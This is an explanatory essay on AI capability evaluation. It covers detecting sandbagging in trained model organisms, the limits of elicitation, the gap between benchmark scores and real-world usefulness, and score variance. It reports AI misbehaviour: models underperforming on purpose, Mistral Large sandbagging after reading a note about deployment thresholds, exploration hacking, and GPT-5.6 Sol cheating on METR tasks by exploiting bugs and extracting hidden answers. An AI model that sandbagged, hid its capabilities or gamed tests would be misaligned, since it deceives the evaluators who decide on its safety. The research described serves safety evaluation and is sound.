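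These four signs were not all independent. The red team had trained Baobab to overuse double negatives and to repeat the options in multiple-choice questions. These habits set off the probes, and Taylor and colleagues say such habits also made benign transcripts look suspicious. The blue team could see that the double negatives were causing alarms, but had no clean way to remove their effect. One check would be to train the same habits into a model known to be benign. If both the probes and the transcript reader then raised alarms, their agreement about Baobab would be weak evidence.

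The tic-tac-toe comparison was also misleading because the trusted model was unusually good at the game, which is why the red team chose it. Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411, a much larger benign model, scored only 4%.

Evaluators' expectations can also affect every method at once. Yew was a copy of the trusted model with extra layers that only made it look larger. The blue team expected a model of that size to be more capable, so it was suspicious of ordinary weaknesses, such as repeating commands that had already failed. It ended up 95% confident that Yew was sandbagging, even though it had been told that an almost identical model was benign.

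Prompting also caused false alarms. The blue team gave the models worked examples and tried sixteen system prompts, and some benign models improved even with irrelevant prompts such as Bible verses. Some of these improvements may have been due to chance. If none of the sixteen prompts has a real effect and the tests are independent, there is still a 56% chance that at least one will produce a statistically significant change at the 5% level. Comparing the results with those of the trusted model didn't solve the problem, because different benign models responded to different prompts.

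### The test that Oak never took

In phase one, the blue team classified only Oak correctly, and partly for the wrong reason. The team was most confident that Oak was sandbagging on the reasoning questions, at 92%, but Oak was not sandbagging there. Its credence was 75% for the hacking challenges, where Oak was sandbagging. On those challenges, the team had noticed that Oak repeatedly failed to use the tools correctly and that a different prompt raised its score by eight points.

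In phase two, the best test would have been to train Oak on one successful hacking attempt and see whether its score on the hacking challenges rose. The team ran out of time to do this for tasks that involve tools. It trained Oak on reasoning questions and coding problems instead, and Oak got no better at hacking. The team's credence for the hacking challenges fell from 75% to 45%, and its overall credence from 93% to 49%.

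If the missing improvement was the only reason for the fall from 75% to 45%, the team was treating a lack of improvement as nearly four times as likely for a benign model as for a sandbagging one. That might be reasonable if sandbagging models were all like Cedar, whose scores rose on many tasks after training on one. But Oak was underperforming on only one kind of task, so there was little underperformance for training on other kinds to remove.

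Suppose the team had thought a sandbagging model was equally likely to underperform broadly or narrowly. Suppose also that training on another task would fail to improve the hacking score of 10% of broad sandbagging models, 95% of narrow ones and 90% of benign models. The average failure rate for sandbagging models would then be 52.5%, so the lack of improvement would have a likelihood ratio of 0.58. This would have lowered the team's credence in sandbagging from 75% to only about 64%.

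The team handled Oak's probes better, testing them by telling Oak to underperform and checking whether the deception scores rose. The scores didn't rise, so the team disregarded the probes, and later analysis confirmed that the probes couldn't detect Oak's sandbagging. Without this test, the team might have taken the probes' failure to detect anything as a sign that Oak was benign.

Cedar's probes seem to have passed the same kind of check, but the team gave the result little weight. It had some reason for caution, because the check shows only that a probe responds to sandbagging. Evaluators also need to find out what else the probe responds to, as Baobab's double negatives show. They must also choose what counts as a normal score. Maple's probe scores looked high compared with a small set of ordinary conversations, but the difference disappeared when the researchers used a larger and more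 varied set.

### What an improvement after training shows

After the game, the researchers ran the test that the blue team had missed. Training on one hacking demonstration raised Oak's score from 28% to about 63%. This result would probably have convinced the blue team that Oak was sandbagging, but it would also have made the hidden deficit look much larger than it was. Oak scored only 41% when the red team restored its performance directly.

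The original model scored 56% before the red team changed it. Of the 35 points, then, 13 match the known deficit, another 15 bring Oak back to the original model's level, and about seven take it higher. Training may have repaired damage that the red team did by accident, helped Oak use the tools, or taught it something new. The true deficit may also have been more than 13 points, if the red team's way of restoring Oak's performance didn't restore all of it.

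The blue team trained a model on the same example many times and kept the version that improved most. This can inflate a score, just as choosing the best of many prompts can.

Benign models also improved after training. The trusted model gained ten points on one group of reasoning questions, as much as Baobab gained on the science questions. It gained the same ten points after training on a coding problem, so an improvement that carries over to other tasks isn't a reliable sign of sandbagging either. Most models scored nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe after training, but the opponent always played the same way, so a model could succeed by copying the moves in the demonstration.

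A gain is also less suspicious if sandbagging is rare. Suppose 80% of sandbagging models and 20% of benign ones gain at least ten points from this kind of training. If 40% of models are sandbagging, as in the game, a model with such a gain has a 73% chance of sandbagging. If only 5% are, the chance is 17%.

Evaluators often don't need to know why a model scored low if they only want to know what it could do after a little training. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers focus for now on training models on the evaluation task to remove any sandbagging, which is easier than proving that it was there. They also want better ways to detect sandbagging, partly so that developers can tell whether their attempts to remove it have worked.

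### Methods that don't teach the task

An improvement is easier to interpret if evaluators can produce it without showing the model how to do the task. They can try this by adding random noise to the model's weights. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) reasoned that noise should make an ordinary model worse, but might disrupt a sandbagging model's underperformance before it destroyed the underlying skill.

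They added increasing amounts of noise and divided the best score by the score without noise. This improvement ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 for models that were not sandbagging, and between 1.18 and 10.3 for those that were. A simple classifier given only the ratios was right 96% of the time on models it hadn't seen.

In the most realistic test, nobody told Mistral Large to underperform, but it found a note suggesting that its developers wouldn't deploy it if it did too well at arithmetic. It then got only two thirds of 30 problems right, while two noisy versions of the model got all 30 right. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because a model with a two-thirds chance on each problem would have less than a 0.3% chance of getting even one perfect score in 500 attempts. The transcripts also count against luck, since the original model mentioned the need to stay below a threshold in its wrong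 answers and the two perfect versions never did.

Tice and colleagues thought that the gains from noise were distinctive enough to identify sandbagging without comparing the model with an ordinary one. When Taylor and colleagues tried the method on Cedar and Oak after the game, the results were much less clear. The average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 where they performed well. The difference was statistically significant, but 1.09 is within the range the earlier study found for ordinary models. Noise sometimes also raised scores after the red team had restored the models' performance, so it may help a model that was merely under-elicited.

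Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) took a more targeted approach in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that carry information from one piece of text to another. The researchers gave four models the same 400 questions twice, once with instructions to answer correctly and once with an incentive to answer wrongly. They measured which heads' activations varied together, sorted the heads into groups, and looked for changes in the connections within each group.

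The connections were weaker during sandbagging in all sixteen comparisons, which covered four models and four ways of forming the groups. The drop was 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points, while rewording the honest instructions changed the figure by at most 0.24 points. The researchers then switched off the small share of heads that had lost the most connections. In one test, this raised Mistral-24B's sandbagging score from about 24% to 53%, while switching off random heads left it at about 22%. The gain was smaller on the full exam of 13,228 questions, at 12 to 18 points. Switching off the chosen heads lowered accuracy under honest instructions by at most 1.25 points in any model.

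This gain is better evidence of an existing skill than a gain from demonstrations would be, because switching off heads adds no information about the task. But the researchers don't claim to have shown that weaker connections cause sandbagging. Their method also needs examples of the same model behaving honestly and dishonestly, and an evaluator with a suspect model may have neither. For models that others had trained to underperform, the researchers had to approximate honest behaviour by writing the first words of each answer. They didn't test whether the method would also raise the scores of a benign model that was simply hard to prompt.

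### Do the results carry over to other models?

A method that works on one model organism may fail on another. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of recovering hidden skills from standard model organisms and from new ones designed to resist elicitation. Prompting worked on both kinds on multiple-choice questions. Steering, which pushes a model's activations in a chosen direction, failed. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the hidden skills of the more resistant models, and the paper recommends fine-tuning wherever evaluators can use it.

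Taylor and colleagues also found that fine-tuning was the most useful method, but prompting failed on Cedar even though some of its tasks were multiple-choice. Niyigaba and colleagues found yet another pattern in tests of several methods on model organisms from *The Elicitation Game*. The table gives the models' accuracy after each method. The "instruct" models came from a version of Mistral trained to follow instructions, and the "base" models came from a version without that training.

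| Method | Standard, base | Standard, instruct | Resistant, base | Resistant, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the first words of the answer | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Giving five worked examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Adding noise to the weights | 16% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Training only the selected attention heads | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

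On the standard models, both kinds of prompting did much better than fine-tuning the whole model. On the resistant base model, fine-tuning did about as well as writing the first words of the answer, and both did far better than worked examples. An evaluator who used only one of these methods could have seriously underestimated at least one model. Adding noise, which had looked promising in the first study, recovered almost nothing from any of the models.

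The poor results for fine-tuning don't necessarily contradict the success with Cedar. Niyigaba and colleagues took their demonstrations from MMLU, the general multiple-choice exam, whereas the blue team used an example from the same set of tasks it was testing the model on. The source of the demonstrations can matter a lot, as it did with Oak. The fine-tuning results also varied a lot between runs. Five runs on the standard base model had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, so a single run could have been very misleading.

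The auditing game is too small to show how often any of these methods would succeed. It used ten model organisms, counting the practice round, and only one blue team. Training on a single demonstration recovered the hidden skills of both sandbagging models in the final game, but two successes out of two are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 22%. Both models also came from the same model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which newer systems have long overtaken.

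Several of the more encouraging results came after the researchers knew which models were sandbagging. They could look for signs in those models, while the blue team had to choose among many methods under time pressure. The training test on Oak is less doubtful than most, because the blue team had already planned to use it and had applied it successfully to Cedar.

It isn't clear whether sandbagging that no one intended would be easier or harder to find. The red team directly trained its models to underperform, so the models didn't need to reason about it in writing. A model that had to work out when to underperform might reveal the sandbagging in its transcripts, as Mistral Large did. But it might also change its behaviour in response to elicitation, which would make its skills harder to recover than Cedar's or Oak's.

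### When elicitation gives an upper bound

The best score from elicitation is normally only a lower bound on a model's capability. Evaluators of dangerous skills also want an upper bound, so they can say what the model will not be able to do. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, examines the assumptions needed to establish an upper bound.

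Fine-tuning can rule out sandbagging only if the training examples include tasks on which the model would underperform. Suppose a developer randomly splits ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing, and the model underperforms on only one. There is a 50% chance that this task ends up in the test, where training may not have affected it. Oak, for example, scored about 63% after training on a hacking demonstration, well above its restored level of 41%. After training on reasoning questions, it still scored about 28%, which was below the restored level and therefore not an upper bound on its capability.

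The training must also reward the model's best performance. People may be unable to demonstrate it because the model is better than they are or works differently. Redwood Research mentions RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks on which AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. Training such a model to copy an expert could make it worse. Taylor and colleagues add that demonstrations from another system might disrupt how a reasoning model works, and that good demonstrations may not exist for open-ended tasks such as research.

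Evaluators can instead use reinforcement learning, rewarding good results and letting the model find its own way to achieve them. This works only if they can recognise good results and the model sometimes produces them. If a model never tries its best approach, evaluators can't reward that approach, a problem called exploration hacking. Redwood Research thinks evaluators could often deal with this problem by suggesting an approach and checking that the model follows it properly.

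Finally, the training must remove the underperformance it penalises, which is doubtful when underperformance is rare. If a model deliberately fails one task in 200, its average score falls by at most half a percentage point, so the training signal to correct it is weak. That task could still be the most important one for safety.

Redwood Research argues that a sandbagging model faces a dilemma. If it underperforms on many tasks, ordinary training is likely to remove the behaviour, but if it underperforms on only a few, its weakness there will stand out. Cedar fits the first half of this argument, because training on most of the tasks raised its scores on the others. Oak fits the second half less well. Its weakness at hacking attracted suspicion, but the small trusted model also failed to use tools properly, so the blue team couldn't tell whether Oak's failures were deliberate. The argument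 is weaker when evaluators don't know what pattern of scores to expect.

For the same reason, an ordinary-looking pattern of scores isn't enough to show that elicitation is unnecessary. Redwood Research suggests that developers could use better scores on easy tasks than on hard ones as evidence against sandbagging, but Cedar's pattern of scores looked unremarkable to the blue team.

An upper bound also depends on who will use the model and how. Evaluators who try to bring out a dangerous skill stand in for the people who might misuse it, so they need at least as much skill and time as those people. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can repeat the evaluation whenever better prompts or tools appear, but one that publishes the weights can't withdraw them after someone finds a better method. In that case, a bound based on today's methods may turn out to be too low.

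Model organisms can test some of these assumptions, but only up to a level of performance that researchers have already seen. The red team knew what Cedar scored when Cedar wasn't sandbagging, so it could confirm that training had recovered Cedar's skills. Researchers have no such score for a skill that no known method brings out, so they can't tell whether their elicitation has fallen short.

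## Why do high test scores coexist with weaker results among people and in real work?

Some models do well on tests but make less difference than their scores suggest once people use them. Evaluators see this more often than sandbagging, in which a model scores lower than it could. Results from tests and from real use sometimes contradict each other, but often they differ only because they measure different things.

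An evaluation can measure whether a model can solve a task, whether it helps a person do the task, or whether that help changes an outcome, such as how much working software reaches users. How much the model helps depends on what the person could already do and how well they use it. Suppose a model solves 80% of a set of tasks, including 80% of the ones people find hard. A novice who would fail 90% of the tasks alone, and who gets and applies a correct answer on a quarter of those the model can solve, gains 18 percentage points (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.25). An expert who would fail only 10% of the tasks alone gains just eight points even if they use every answer perfectly. Either gain may be lost if someone else has to redo the work or if nobody wants the result.

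### Developers who thought they were faster

In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial of AI help for programmers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). In the trial, 16 developers worked on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, the developers had contributed to their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code.

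The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. When developers could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

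The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, the jobs took 19% longer when they could use AI.

The developers could generally tell long jobs from short ones. Their forecasts for individual jobs had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times in both conditions. But a developer does each job only once, and never sees how long it would have taken in the other condition. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which they may have mistaken for speed.

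Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: the developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. The trial was too small to separate these causes, but most of them concern how well the tool suited these developers and their projects. A newcomer to the same code, or an expert starting a small new program, might have saved time with the same models.

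METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The table compares the results, which METR (2026) published in February. A negative number means AI saved time.

| Estimate | Change in time when developers could use AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast for the first trial | −39% | |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast for the first trial | −38% | |
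| Developers' forecast for the first trial | −24% | |
| Developers' estimate after the first trial | −20% | |
| Measured in the first trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Measured in the second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Measured in the second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates are compatible with no effect, but the returning developers' result is very different from the first trial's. If the two estimates were independent, chance would produce a difference that large only about 2% of the time. Better tools or more practice may explain part of the difference, although the ten developers who came back may not be typical of the original sixteen.

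METR considers the new data unreliable because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some declined to take part, though METR's cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 may also have contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks from the study because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Others ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited.

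Holding back jobs could hide a large benefit from AI. Suppose the jobs that new developers held back would have taken a fifth of their time without AI, and that AI would have halved that time. The overall saving would then be 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 13%, instead of the measured 4%. For this reason, METR thinks that its estimates are probably lower bounds, and that developers in early 2026 were getting more from AI than a year before.

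Surveying people avoids the need to forbid AI but again relies on self-assessment. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. March 2025 fell during the original trial, when developers believed AI was speeding them up although it was slowing them down. The survey doesn't strictly contradict the trial, since its respondents were different people and they estimated value rather than speed. A developer might use AI to take on more valuable work without finishing any given job sooner.

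But METR doubts that the gains were as large as people reported. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the earlier trial, and an initial look at some respondents' public work suggested that the highest estimates were exaggerated. Developers in the earlier trial reported a saving although there was none, so a similar report from someone else is only weak evidence of a real saving.

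### Code that passes the tests

The slowdown seemed to conflict with benchmark results, because at the time of the first trial the best models could fix about half the faults in a popular benchmark by themselves. One possible explanation is that code can pass a benchmark's tests and still need a lot of work before anyone can use it.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined this on 18 tasks from two of the projects in the trial. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each task alone, and its code passed 38% of the time on unseen tests written by the projects' developers. METR staff read 15 of the attempts, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to use. All four passing attempts lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or poor documentation.

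The staff estimated that the passing attempts needed 26 minutes of repair on average, and that all 15 attempts averaged 42 minutes. The projects' own developers had taken 1.3 hours on average to do the jobs from scratch. On these figures, starting from the agent's code should have saved time, so unfinished code by itself doesn't explain the slowdown. However, the staff made their estimates by comparing each attempt with the finished human version, while a developer at work has no such version and has to find the faults before repairing them.

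In March 2026, METR published a larger comparison using tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source projects that grades a model's code by running tests. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. The maintainers came from three projects and didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

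The maintainers also judged 47 changes by human developers that the projects had accepted years earlier, and said they would accept only 68% of them. Expert judgement is evidently noisy, and a rejection doesn't always mean the code is bad. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% became an adjusted score of 50%. Even with this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. On average, the models' adjusted scores were about 24 percentage points below their test scores.

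METR's error margins don't include the uncertainty in the 68%. With only 47 changes, the true figure could be from about 54% to 80%, so the model with an adjusted score of 50% could really score from 43% to 63%. This isn't enough to close the gap, but it makes the gap's exact size uncertain. It is even less certain that the gap is widening. Scores from maintainers rose by 9.6 points a year less than test scores did, but when METR looked only at models that had led the field on release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points and was no longer statistically significant.

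The maintainers' reasons show which rejections conflict with the test results. Some changes passed the tests but didn't fix the fault or had bugs. In these cases the two methods disagree about whether the model solved the problem, and the tests were probably wrong. Other changes worked but were untidy or ignored the project's conventions. The tests didn't check for this, so rejecting these changes doesn't contradict the test results.

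METR doesn't conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable code. The models had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their code after a reviewer comments on it. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the style problems. Evaluators could test for this by giving the models the maintainers' comments and having the maintainers judge the revised code. A large rise in acceptance would suggest that the gap came mostly from under-elicitation. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and several generations of models have since overtaken it, so the gap may now be quite different.

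### More code, slightly more software

Even when AI speeds up individual developers, they may not release much more software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Using records of when each developer first adopted an AI tool, they compared each adopter with a similar developer from the same week one year earlier. Comparing adopters with developers from the same year would have been misleading because many who seemed not to use AI were probably using it privately.

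The table shows activity after developers adopted three successive kinds of tool: code autocompletion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. A commit is a set of changes that a developer saves together, and a pull request is a request for others on a project to review and accept changes. A release is a version packaged for people to use.

| Measure | Activity with all three kinds of tool, relative to none |
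|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

An evaluator who counted commits would report a rise of 180%, and one who counted releases would report 30%. These figures are compatible because they measure different stages of the same developers' work.

Demirer and colleagues think that human work causes the decline from one stage to the next. AI can write code quickly, but people still have to review it, combine it with other code and decide when to release it. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for the human effort. If the two had equal weight in a single stage, this elasticity would give

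output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

where code, effort and output all start at 1. If code rises to 2.8 and effort stays the same, output rises to only 1.24. With an unlimited supply of code it would reach 1.26. The equal weights are only an illustration, but they show why a better code-writing model might hardly affect releases until the later stages also change.

Another explanation is that much of the extra code isn't extra work. An AI tool may write fifty lines where a person would write ten, or split one change into several commits. Becker and colleagues criticised earlier studies for measuring output by counting code. In their own trial, developers wrote 47% more lines for jobs of the same forecast length when they could use AI, even though the jobs took longer. Releases are harder to inflate this way, although one release may contain much more new work than another.

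These tools weren't assigned at random, so developers might have adopted them just as they were becoming busier. Demirer and colleagues matched developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and found no sign that adopters had already been pulling ahead. As a check, they also ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI. These steps make that explanation less likely but can't rule it out.

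The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in most of the four online stores in the study, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of them. A growing share of new apps attract almost no users. The data can't show whether the extra apps are poor or people need more time to find them. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, where AI may have had more effect.

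The slowdown that Becker and colleagues found is also compatible with the extra releases that Demirer and colleagues found. Becker's trial timed a few experts using early-2025 tools on tasks they had defined in advance. Demirer's GitHub study counted the output of a much broader group between 2022 and 2026, and found larger effects among less active developers. The results would conflict only if someone generalized either one to all programmers.

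### Novices in a biology laboratory

Language models outperform experts on several written tests of laboratory biology, including questions about planning experiments and working out why they failed. Governments and AI developers worry that such a model could help someone with little training make a dangerous virus. But a written test doesn't measure what a beginner can do with the model's answers.

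*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested this with 153 novices, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without guidance on five laboratory tasks. Three of these formed a core sequence representing the main steps in producing a virus. Assessors didn't know which group each sample came from.

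Four people with AI help completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The group with AI did better on four of the five separate tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The closest to significance was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, so the models may have helped people get further even when they didn't finish.

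Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI help multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This doesn't contradict the slightly lower completion rate in the AI group, because the estimate is for a single task, not for finishing three. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it is less convincing than one planned in advance.

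The interval includes harm, no effect and a large benefit. If 20% of novices would succeed at some task without AI, a ratio of 0.74 would lower this to about 15%, 1.42 would raise it to 28%, and 2.62 would raise it to 52%. Values near the middle are more likely than those at the ends. Hong and colleagues put the probability of some benefit at 85.5%. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which fits their figures well, the chance that AI more than doubles the success rate is about 13%. Reporting that the trial found no effect would therefore ignore most of its results.

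The comparison of the core sequence is even less informative. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the sequence. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The trial would have had about a 95% chance of finding no significant difference if AI had no effect, and a 64% chance if AI doubled the odds. Learning only that the difference wasn't significant therefore favours "no effect" over "doubled odds" by a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. An evaluator who had thought the two equally likely should now give "no effect" a 60% probability. If the alternative is tripled odds, the ratio is about 3.5 and the probability of "no effect" rises to 78%. The trial is thus better evidence against a very large effect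 than against a moderate one.

Before the trial's results came out, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the sequence. The results clearly refute the 27% forecast, but the trial couldn't measure the ratio between the groups precisely enough to refute the prediction that AI would roughly double the success rate.

Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why strong test scores didn't produce a clear benefit. Experts write the test questions using the right technical terms, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. Some of the skills are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. During the trial, people with AI came to think less of its help, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped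 them.

The participants may also not have used the models well. They had only four hours of training in how to use them, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. People who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells, but those who were struggling may have asked for more help, which would hide any benefit. A trial could test this explanation by giving one group much longer training with the same models. If that group did much better, lack of practice would explain part of the gap.

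The trial could overstate or understate the real danger. The organisers supplied a working laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks, and didn't ask anyone to carry out the whole process, so an untrained person acting alone would face further obstacles. But developers have since released much stronger models, and people are becoming more skilled at using them. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

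### Agents as AI researchers

Several developers hope that AI systems will soon do AI research, but the evidence that they can comes mostly from tasks that a computer can grade automatically. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) mention cases of agents beating human experts at improving the training of small language models. Developers also report benefits in their own work. In July 2026, OpenAI advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, although Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page system card doesn't mention this.

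In such tasks, somebody has already decided what to improve and how to measure it. A researcher usually has to choose the hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle them, and recognise when an approach has failed. One way to test these skills is to send AI-written papers to a conference and see whether reviewers accept them. But when the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. If each paper has a 5% chance of acceptance, thirty submissions have a 79% chance of at least one acceptance.

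Kirgis and colleagues instead used what they call shadow evaluations. They took the research questions from two papers whose authors had submitted them to NeurIPS but not yet made them public, so an agent couldn't have learned the answers. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data in tables no longer resemble the data a model learned from. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, along with $3,000 to spend on the model, time on specialised processors, and internet access. Each paper's authors then marked the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

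They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, and rejected both. They complained of poorly chosen data, conclusions that went far beyond the evidence, and writing so dense that they could hardly tell what the agent had found. Both papers also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit.

The engineering went much better. The agents reviewed earlier research, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed one fault in the harness, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but they didn't have to help with the experiments. Before the trial, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

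The agents were weakest at deciding what to do. They proposed ideas similar to the original authors' but dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personalities had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents used less than half of their model budget.

The agents also made poor use of criticism. An AI reviewer that they could consult rejected every draft, often for the same reasons that the human authors later gave. In response, the agents added qualifications to their claims instead of designing better experiments. This might mean that models recognise bad research more easily than they produce good research. But both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts. Kirgis and colleagues would need to test the reviewer on good papers to learn whether it can tell them from bad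 ones.

Two failures are little evidence about a success rate. By the earlier calculation for repeated failures, they are compatible at the 95% level with a true rate as high as 78%. The low marks make the failures more informative than the count alone, since neither paper came close to acceptance. However, the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. The trial also doesn't show that people would have done better in the same six days, because the original authors had worked for months and no other human researchers were given the task with that time limit. Still, the agents left some of their budget unspent, which suggests that lack of resources wasn't their main difficulty.

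The weakness could also have come from the harness. To check, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two questions with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's harness for its own models, and saw nearly all the same failures. This makes a fault in the first harness a less likely explanation, but both models may still do better with instructions designed for research. The researchers plan to try newer models and better harnesses on more papers.

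These rejections are consistent with the agents' successes on tasks that a computer can mark. The same runs produced competent engineering and poor research, so the two are evidently different abilities. OpenAI's report that a model saved weeks of work could also be accurate, since people had presumably decided what the smaller model was for and how to judge it.

The overall speedup in research depends on how much of the work agents can do. Suppose engineering takes 40% of the time on a typical project, and agents do it ten times faster than people. The project then needs 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 of its former time, so it goes about 1.6 times as fast. Even if agents did the engineering instantly, the project would go only about 1.7 times as fast, because people would still spend as long as before choosing questions and judging answers.

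## Why can one model get different scores on the same test?

Many of the gaps in the previous section arose because researchers measured different things, such as code written and software released. But a model's scores can also differ widely on the same tasks if evaluators change the rule for counting a success, the software around the model, or the way they obtain its answer.

Variants of one test share its items and any faults in them, so they are rarely conditionally independent, and a spread in their scores isn't a disagreement between independent methods. Close agreement between variants, as in Epoch AI's rerun of GPQA Diamond, is therefore weak evidence that the test measures the right thing. But a gap between variants is easier to explain than a gap between separate methods, because the evaluators know what they changed.

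### Counting runs that break the rules

METR reports how capable a model is as a length of time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, define the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes half the time. It is a measure of difficulty, not of how long the model works. METR times human experts on each task, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as the human time rises:

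chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the horizon, and b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as t increases. When t equals h, that chance is 50%.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in this way, but the model often cheated, exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task prohibited. On one task, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness, and the horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated.

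| How METR counts cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. The interval in the first row ends at 40 hours, below both other estimates, because it includes the uncertainty under one counting rule but not the uncertainty from the choice of rule.

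An invented example shows why the rule matters so much. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that take people 16 hours each. It solves four and fails two without cheating, and cheats on the other four. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the evaluators discard those runs, and 80% if cheating counts as success. If the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles (b = 1), the three horizons are about 11, 32 and 64 hours. If the odds fall by only a third with each doubling, the horizons are about 8, 52 and 171 hours. The spread is wider because, on a flatter curve, task length must change more to bring the success rate to 50%.

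Results on longer tasks would help determine the curve, but METR's tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR says 270 hours is well beyond the range it can measure reliably.

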